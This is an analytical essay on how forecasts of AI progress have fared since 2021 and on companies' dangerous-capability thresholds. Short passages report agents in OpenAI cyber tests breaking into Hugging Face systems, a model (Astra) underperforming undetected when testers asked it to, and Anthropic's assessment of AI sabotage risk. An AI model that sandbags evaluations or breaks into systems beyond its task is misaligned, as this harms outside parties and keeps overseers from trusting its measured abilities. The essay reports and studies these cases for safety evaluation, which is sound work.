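Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers a hint of this. It found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, except on an index based on a test called WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such restricted conditions. This is little more than a plausible guess, since there is only one exception to explain.

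### A trend that bent in 2026

Until late 2026, outsiders knew little about how the pretraining losses of the leading models had changed. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record and proposed the measure as a shared basis for safety standards. The figures cover 13 models and show how well each predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that it had not trained on. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of them. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, they translate into these typical probabilities for the right token:

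| Point on the scale | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

If someone in 2023 had learned that a future model would give the right token a 47% chance instead of 40%, they could not have worked out from this that the model would make important discoveries in mathematics. In a comment reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale. The same difficulty applies to OpenAI's expectations for 0.68 to 0.70.

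The loss itself also began to fall faster than its earlier trend. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

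If computation grows by the same factor every year, a scaling law predicts that the reducible part of the loss shrinks by the same fraction every year, so the yearly fall gets smaller. To make the loss fall seven times as fast from a similar level, a developer that had been increasing its computation by half each year would have to start increasing it about 17-fold each year (1.5^7), or find training methods that lower the loss by as much. The law can still be correct, because OpenAI changed how fast it increased its computation or improved its methods, and the law does not forecast either.

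gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The hypothesis to beat, according to gw, is that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements that had accumulated in the meantime, and used computing power that was already available.

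The record fits that account reasonably well. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of 0.91. If OpenAI reached 0.76 around the autumn of 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, nearly twice the slow pace but only about a quarter of the fast one. Nostalgebraist found a similar pattern in the capability index. The rate of improvement roughly doubled once for OpenAI's models, in 2024, and once for Anthropic's, in late 2025. Someone who followed only the best score from any company could mistake these for two successive accelerations of the whole field.

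Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, though the blog's author doubts it. The blog also reports that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the rule that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the early part of the record would look flatter than it should.

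Capability indices did not bend at the same time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, published on 5 December, that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, which the pretraining loss does not include. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the effect of everything besides the loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight score, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is not sure that this applies to the leading closed models.

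A forecaster at the end of 2026 can extend the record in at least two ways. If the bend was mostly delayed progress and the loss returns to falling by about 0.04 a year, the loss will be near 0.72 in the autumn of 2027. If the new pace continues, it will be near 0.60. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities in a range between these two values.

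## How forecasts of language-model progress have scored since 2021

Forecasts of language models' abilities are easier to judge than the old forecasts about chess and Go, because since 2021 researchers have collected many language-model forecasts from defined groups of people before the results were known, with dates and often probabilities.

### Two early contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict scores on several AI tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them, and the forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's model Minerva solved 50% in June 2022, close to what they had expected for June 2025.

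The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a larger contest between June and October 2022. Its announcement, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, describes 169 participants who tried to persuade each other as well as forecast. Some were experts on the subjects in question. Others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they had given to results that AI later achieved:

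| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four. But under Brier scoring, where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst, an 8.6% forecast of something that happens gets 0.84 and a 2.3% forecast gets 0.95, while a 50% forecast gets 0.25.

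### The LEAP panel

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to the same people every month. Its 339 experts come from universities, companies and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

An opening question concerned FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. It covered the three easier levels, on which the best model in April 2025 had scored 19%. These were the median forecasts of the best score:

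| Group | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Public | 27% | 38% | 50% |

Superforecasters gave similar answers to the experts. The best score at the end of 2025 was about 41%, just inside the typical expert's middle range of 23% to 41% for that date. But by September 2026 the best score was 94%, and the typical expert had seen only a one-in-four chance of passing 93% by the end of 2030.

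Other groups had forecast the same score for the end of 2025, and they did not all guess low:

| Group | Median |
|---|---|
| 15 users of the forecasting site Metaculus | 66% |
| 353 people in a survey by the website AI Digest | 40% |
| LEAP experts | 31% |
| LEAP public | 27% |

Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) drew few forecasters, and half of its probability lay between 52% and 78%, well above the result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that the median forecast in the AI Digest survey was almost perfect because two errors offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were well below the final result, and those made after it were somewhat above.

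The two surveys also gave people different starting figures for o3. The AI Digest showed OpenAI's own figure of 24%, while LEAP showed 19%, from Epoch AI's tests. The AI Digest group's forecast of 40% multiplies the starting odds of solving a problem by 2.1, and the LEAP group's forecast of 31% multiplies them by 1.9. The two groups therefore expected nearly the same improvement, and most of the nine-point gap between their forecasts came from the different starting figures.

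LEAP's experts did worse on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. In November and December 2025, their median forecasts for its hard level were 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But a reader commented under the article that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The 95% interval for its true success rate therefore runs from about 12% to 62%. Other models soon scored higher, so the 2030 forecast was still much too low, but GPT-5.2's result alone is weak evidence of how large the error was.

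### METR's time horizon

Test scores have a ceiling of 100%. METR designed a measure without one. It collects software tasks that range from seconds to many hours of human work and times skilled people as they do them. It then has an AI attempt each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

odds of success = (h / t)^b

where t is the time a person needs, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A task of length h has odds of 1, or a 50% chance. Suppose h is four hours and b is 1. The odds on a one-hour task are then 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance, so the AI's 80% time horizon is one hour. On an eight-hour task its chance is 33%. The hours describe the human's work, and the AI may need only a few minutes.

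Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked participants to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the start was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos.

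Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. This was METR's estimate of the long-run pace when it introduced the measure in March 2025, but it had already noted faster doubling, about every four months, since 2024. At that pace the record would reach 6.4 hours by the end of 2026.

The experts' forecasts for later years imply an even slower pace. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which leaves at least three years after the end of 2026 for a little over one doubling, or at least 29 months per doubling. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. These medians come from different people's answers, so they need not fit together exactly, but METR's past measurements showed no sign of such a slowdown.

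### The mathematics results of 2026

The largest errors were in forecasts about research mathematics. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences took part. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose those seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one.

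Survey respondents gave several pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. The exact median year depends on the method, so 2054 is best read as "decades away".

By the summer of 2025 forecasters expected success sooner, but still not soon. LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027. The figures for 2030 and 2040 were 20% and 60%. This is what happened in 2026:

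| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 May | OpenAI resolves the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how often one distance can occur among points on a plane |
| September | OpenAI solves the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids |
| 6 October | OpenAI publishes hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proves the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers |
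| By 24 November | OpenAI and Anthropic prove VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, and OpenAI proves how fast the work of multiplying large matrices must grow |

In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Williams describes the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, the proof-checking program. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checkers. Williams counts 706 significant results in the October release. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson counts 372.

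People close to the subject were still surprised in November. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls being asked at a dinner the night before the announcement whether a proof was still several years away. He warned against being sure, but four days later the matrix result shocked him too. He writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected a proof of this kind to be much easier than settling P versus NP.

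Many of the doubters on the LEAP panel reasoned as Dreyfus did about chess. They wrote that such problems need new concepts and "truly out of the box thinking", and that language models only recombine patterns. One, a mathematician, thought the models of 2025 could not do creative mathematics at all. That may have been true of them, but the question was about the models of 2027 and later.

The 10% forecast partly reflected the Clay institute's prize rules. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and several panellists gave low forecasts because they thought this made a date of 2027 almost impossible, however good the AI.

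Forecasters may also have overestimated how hard the Riemann hypothesis was for people. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with colleagues months earlier. If the draft is correct, people could also prove the hypothesis without AI.

### Comparing the forecasters

Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP panellist, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results in October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he says, what the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

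The low ranking of superforecasters fits the 2022 tournament, where they gave every AI result a lower probability than the experts did. It fits LEAP less well, because the two groups gave similar answers on FrontierMath, and by spring 2026 superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts on METR's time horizon.

One of Todd's examples is probably misdated. He says he forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, and that most people forecast less. But LEAP asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, and the expert median for 2025 was 31%. If his 32% was for 2025, it was too low by nine points, not by more than 60. His forecast that AI had a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 remains a clear miss, as he admits.

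People have also tried to predict when AI would match superforecasters at forecasting. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver guessed 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen guessed one to two. Several AI systems probably matched superforecasters during 2026 on ForecastBench, a test made of real forecasting questions, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions settled so far mostly concern the near future and topics with plenty of data, which suit AI. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its point about the questions is fair.

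Company leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Of the five forecasts it had settled by August 2026, four had failed. Three of those came from company heads:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code within months;
- Sam Altman of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025;
- Elon Musk of xAI, that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

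The site scores what it calls the loudest predictions, and it marks a forecast that comes true six months late the same as one that never comes true. Todd counted the delay instead. Under his rule, Musk's December 2024 forecast, which allowed about a year, has until the end of 2027 to come true. A hint from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did very well. In January 2025 he said his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half, and OpenAI solved one 20 months later.

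The ledger's only hit was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano at 8%. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but calling it a hit obscures how far even he was from expecting the medal.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is the most detailed forecast of rapid AI progress. It describes, month by month, how AI could automate programming and then AI research, leading to superintelligence by late 2027. It includes enough numbers to be checked against actual progress.

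In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, and raised this to about 75% in July. The scenario's last year begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At the 65% pace, it would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The single figure combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, the scenario's forecast was a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. On METR's time horizon, the result depends on which forecast is used. Progress ran at 104% of the pace implied by the model behind the scenario, but at 66% of the pace on the published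 graph, which contained an error.

The estimated pace also depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by subject gives 58% to 66%, while treating each one separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at 70% to 90%, but it drops some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. SWE-bench was one of the slowest items, so leaving it out may explain part of the apparent speed-up.

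The scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, not their median forecast. The most likely date can be much earlier than the median when long delays are possible. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030, and at three quarters of the scenario's pace, such an AI would still arrive before then.

The AI Digest survey gives a more even picture of 2025, because its respondents mostly expected fast progress and still erred in both directions:

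| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

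They also guessed 20 points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills.

Revenue was the worst miss, although the forecast looked only a year ahead. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on old numbers for OpenAI, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure still gives only $19 billion, so the outdated figure explains only a small part of the error.

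Most forecasters also expected AI to have little visible effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. They deserve some credit, since several company leaders were warning of rapid job losses, but it is nearly always safe to forecast that a whole economy won't change much within two years. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

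### Two trends and a misleading scale

Todd says his own forecasts were low partly because he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster progress would last.

Suppose an ability doubled every eight months on the old trend and doubles every four months on the new one. Over 16 months, it grows fourfold on the old trend and 16-fold on the new one. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of six months expects it to grow about 6.3-fold. If the new trend holds, actual growth will be about 2.5 times the forecast. If the old trend returns, the forecast will be almost 60% too high.

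A forecaster who thinks both trends are equally likely and must name one number can reasonably choose the midpoint, though it will look wrong whichever trend continues. Putting a narrow range around the midpoint is a mistake, because neither trend leads there. A better forecast gives both outcomes with a probability for each.

Todd's other mistake was to read percentages as if every point were the same size. The log-odds scale used for chess ratings shows the problem:

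| Rise in score | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 2.0 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.111 | 0.136 | 1.2 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.111 | 0.250 | 2.3 |
| 50% to 67% | 1.00 | 2.03 | 2.0 |
| 90% to 95% | 9.0 | 19.0 | 2.1 |

A model that goes from 2% to 4% has improved by about as much as one that goes from 10% to 20%, and by far more than one that goes from 10% to 12%. If the first model took a year to improve, someone who expects the score to keep rising two points a year will forecast 6% and then 8% for the next two years, while someone who expects the odds to keep doubling will forecast about 8% and then 14%.

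This correction helps most when scores are near 0% or 100%, but it explains little of what happened on FrontierMath in 2026. Between April and December 2025, the best score rose from 19% to 41%. Continuing that rise for another nine months gives about 64% in a straight line and about 68% in log-odds. The actual score was 94%, so most of the error came from progress speeding up again.

LEAP's experts had instead expected growth to slow. Their median forecasts imply that the odds of a correct answer would grow about 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2025, 1.65-fold a year until the end of 2027 and 1.35-fold a year after that. Some argued that the fastest progress was over and that scores were nearing the flat top of an S-shaped curve. But when log-odds rise at a constant rate, percentage scores follow an S-curve that starts to flatten only at 50%, and the best score at the time was 19%.

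Forecasters can also overestimate future progress after a sudden jump. After o3's leap on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's reviewer expected a score above 50% by the end of 2025 and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast, but the score stayed at 41%.

### Correlated questions and one fast period

Most of these results depend on the same few events, so they shouldn't be counted as dozens of separate tests of forecasters. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four happened. But a model that gets better at reasoning gets better on all four tests. If the outcomes always rose or fell together, the chance would be as high as 2.3%, or about one in 43. The actual chance implied by their forecasts lies between these figures, which still counts against the superforecasters, but far less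 than the first figure suggests.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were at least 30 times too high. So a general distrust of new technology does not explain why they underestimated AI, which moved faster than past trends during these years.

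Nearly all the AI forecasts cover a period in which progress sped up at least once, so a forecaster who always guessed high would have scored well without understanding the subject, but would have done badly on chess in 1958. Open Philanthropy analyzed an earlier Metaculus tournament and found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

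That difference matters because benchmarks are cleaner than real work. RE-Bench gives a model a well-defined research task and quick feedback, while a research team has to manage millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. In mathematics, success on tests carried over into research. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. But proofs are unusually easy to check, and the lack of a visible effect on GDP suggests most other work has changed more slowly.

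People's ranges were better than their central guesses. Respondents to the AI Digest survey could add an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The intervals were wide enough for most test scores, with 87% containing the SWE-bench Verified result and 76% the FrontierMath result. The revenue intervals were much too narrow, and only 58% contained the answer.

Accuracy on such questions is not yet a guide to whose forecasts about the more distant future to trust. Respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 did no better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 settled questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' beliefs about the risk of human extinction by 2100.

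## Forecasting when AI reaches dangerous capabilities

Most forecasts that researchers have scored since 2021 were about test results, revenue and mathematics. AI companies also need to forecast when their models will be able to help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computers, so they can have safeguards ready first.

A dangerous capability threshold describes in advance an ability that would call for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such thresholds in most of the twelve company policies it compared. A company tests its new models against the threshold, and if a model meets it, the company tightens security, limits who can use the model or delays its release. These steps take time, so a company that waits until a model has clearly met the threshold may act too late.

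### How three companies draw the line

In 2023 Anthropic defined several levels of ability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company promised to pause development if it could not have the safeguards ready before a model reached the next level. Anthropic gave up that unconditional promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it clearly leads the field and cannot make a strong case that its models are safe, or if all its closest rivals have strong safeguards that it cannot yet match.

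The current policy has four thresholds. The first is helping people with basic technical training produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and the second is replacing the few specialists who could develop new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily, for instance inside AI companies, that sabotage by the AI could make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth is the automation of research, especially AI research.

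Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computation each year and get three times as much out of each unit, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

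On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the filing is about where the company's research is heading and the safety document is about a single model. In February, Anthropic (2026) had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of an easier threshold, the automation of entry-level AI research, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

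*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. Its chief executive, Amodei, announced the pause in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

OpenAI defines two levels of dangerous capability. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before a High model is released. A Critical model also needs them during development.

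Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company takes extra measures. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes early-warning tests meant to raise an alarm before a model reaches one of these levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off such an alarm in 2025. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model reached no critical level, but its cyber ability had grown enough that Google began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. In April 2026 the company added "tracked" levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, supports the addition but criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement.

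### Four weeks with Astra

OpenAI got much less warning of its first Critical model. It had released its first model with High cyber capability only in February 2026. In early August, after a few days of tests on an unreleased model, Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this on 7 August, the day after the decision. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. The company released it two days later but limited who could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

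OpenAI halted work on Astra that did not meet new security rules. It had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after agents in one of its cyber tests broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause and reports that the largest planned training run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August.

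The framework partly worked, because OpenAI had a definition and a list of duties ready when the results came in. But the company learned that the threshold was near from tests on a model it had already built. A forecast made in the spring could have given it months to prepare, instead of the 27 days between the public warning and the release.

Deciding whether Astra had crossed the line also took judgement. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The expert tests that OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system. OpenAI had to extrapolate from those to "many" systems, and it chose the more cautious reading.

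### What a failed test leaves open

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's abilities, for example by giving it tools, letting it reason at length or allowing many attempts. METR found elicitation requirements in only seven of the twelve policies.

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, including letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer. This omission can matter a great deal because a model that nearly always fails on one try may still succeed for someone who tries many times.

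Anthropic's first policy had also required its tests to leave enough room below a threshold that a model with six times the effective computation would not reach it. Chess programmers could have calculated such a buffer. Six times the speed is about 2.6 doublings, which adds 155 to 260 rating points at 60 to 100 points per doubling. Anthropic had no comparable figure for dangerous abilities, and in 2024 it dropped the sixfold rule because it could not make such predictions confidently. It considered the immediate risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

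Two years later, Anthropic was less sure that abilities would improve smoothly with scale. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the chance that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its case that sabotage by its models is unlikely. Anthropic argues first that the models are probably not good at acting covertly. It also argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its precautions would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The safety case therefore rests partly on a capability forecast, which Anthropic has to repeat for each stronger model.

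Elicitation may also get harder. Nobody had to wonder whether Deep Blue was deliberately playing below its strength. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without getting caught when testers pushed it to. The testers had asked for this behaviour, so the result doesn't show that Astra tends to do it unprompted, but it means a low score from such a model is weaker evidence of low capability than it used to be.

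### Counting computation instead

Legislators have set thresholds based on training compute, which can be measured without eliciting a model's capabilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, unless it can show that the presumption is wrong. California's SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

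Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will take, so rules that set a computation threshold can give a warning earlier than any test. They also leave little room for argument. But they rely on a forecast that dangerous ability tracks training computation, and therefore that models below the threshold need less attention.

The history of games only partly supports this forecast, since playing strength tracked computing power closely in chess but much less closely in Go. Better methods also reduce the computation that a given ability requires. If developers get three times as much out of each operation every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that needs 10^25 operations today could be matched in two years with only about 1.1 × 10^24. After a little over two years, the requirement would be a tenth as large, a reduction equal to the gap between the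 European and Californian thresholds.

A rule written in 1997 that defined a championship-level chess machine by Deep Blue's speed would miss the modern program that plays at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994.

Neither law counts the computation used to run a model after training, although a model that fails at a task can succeed with many attempts or long reasoning. Training computation is an easy way to decide which developers to look at first, but a small amount of it is weak evidence that a model is safe, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold.

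### Biology: one forecast too late, another too early

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies of AI and biological risk, and in them forecasters made opposite mistakes.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, developed with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

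*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that most participants expected AI to match the best team of virologists on a virology test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, at least five years earlier. The researchers discovered this only when they measured how well teams of virologists did in a follow-up baselining study. Participants therefore had to guess both how well the best team would do and how fast AI would improve, and some of their error may have come from overrating the virologists.

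The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached this level on the test. AI had already reached that level, so the experts' answers seem to imply the higher figure. But when the institute asked another group a similar question months after o3's result, the median was again 0.3%. The groups and questions differed, so the comparison is loose. People may treat a hypothetical test result as a sign of great general ability, then think less of the test once an AI has passed it.

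In the later study, the forecasters had to predict how much AI would help in a real laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks, the materials and very little instruction to complete three core tasks in molecular biology. It assigned them at random to use either the internet alone or the internet and the language models of mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the results with the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three tasks:

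| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the actual results, five of 76 people succeeded without AI and four of 77 succeeded with it. With so few successes, the true effect of AI could be anywhere from about nine percentage points worse to six points better. Even the top of that range is well below the 15-point gain that the overall medians suggest.

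Virologists know this work best, but their forecasts were the furthest off. Superforecasters' forecasts were the closest, although they had done worse than experts at predicting AI's mathematics results. A habit of expecting little from AI would explain both of the superforecasters' results, since low forecasts are more accurate when AI does worse than expected.

Together the studies suggest that a model can answer difficult questions about laboratory work without helping a beginner do it. SecureBio, which helped create the virology test, says in its *2025 in Review* that the link between such scores and real-world risk is an open question. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already described research on the subject as young and often speculative.

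The experiment cannot show that the models of late 2026 are safe, because they are much stronger than the ones it tested. It also did not measure how much AI helps people with scientific training. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the experiment were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, because forecasts of slow, steady growth did badly on AI test scores. However, success in the lab may not rise with test scores.

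### Cyber ability outran its own trend

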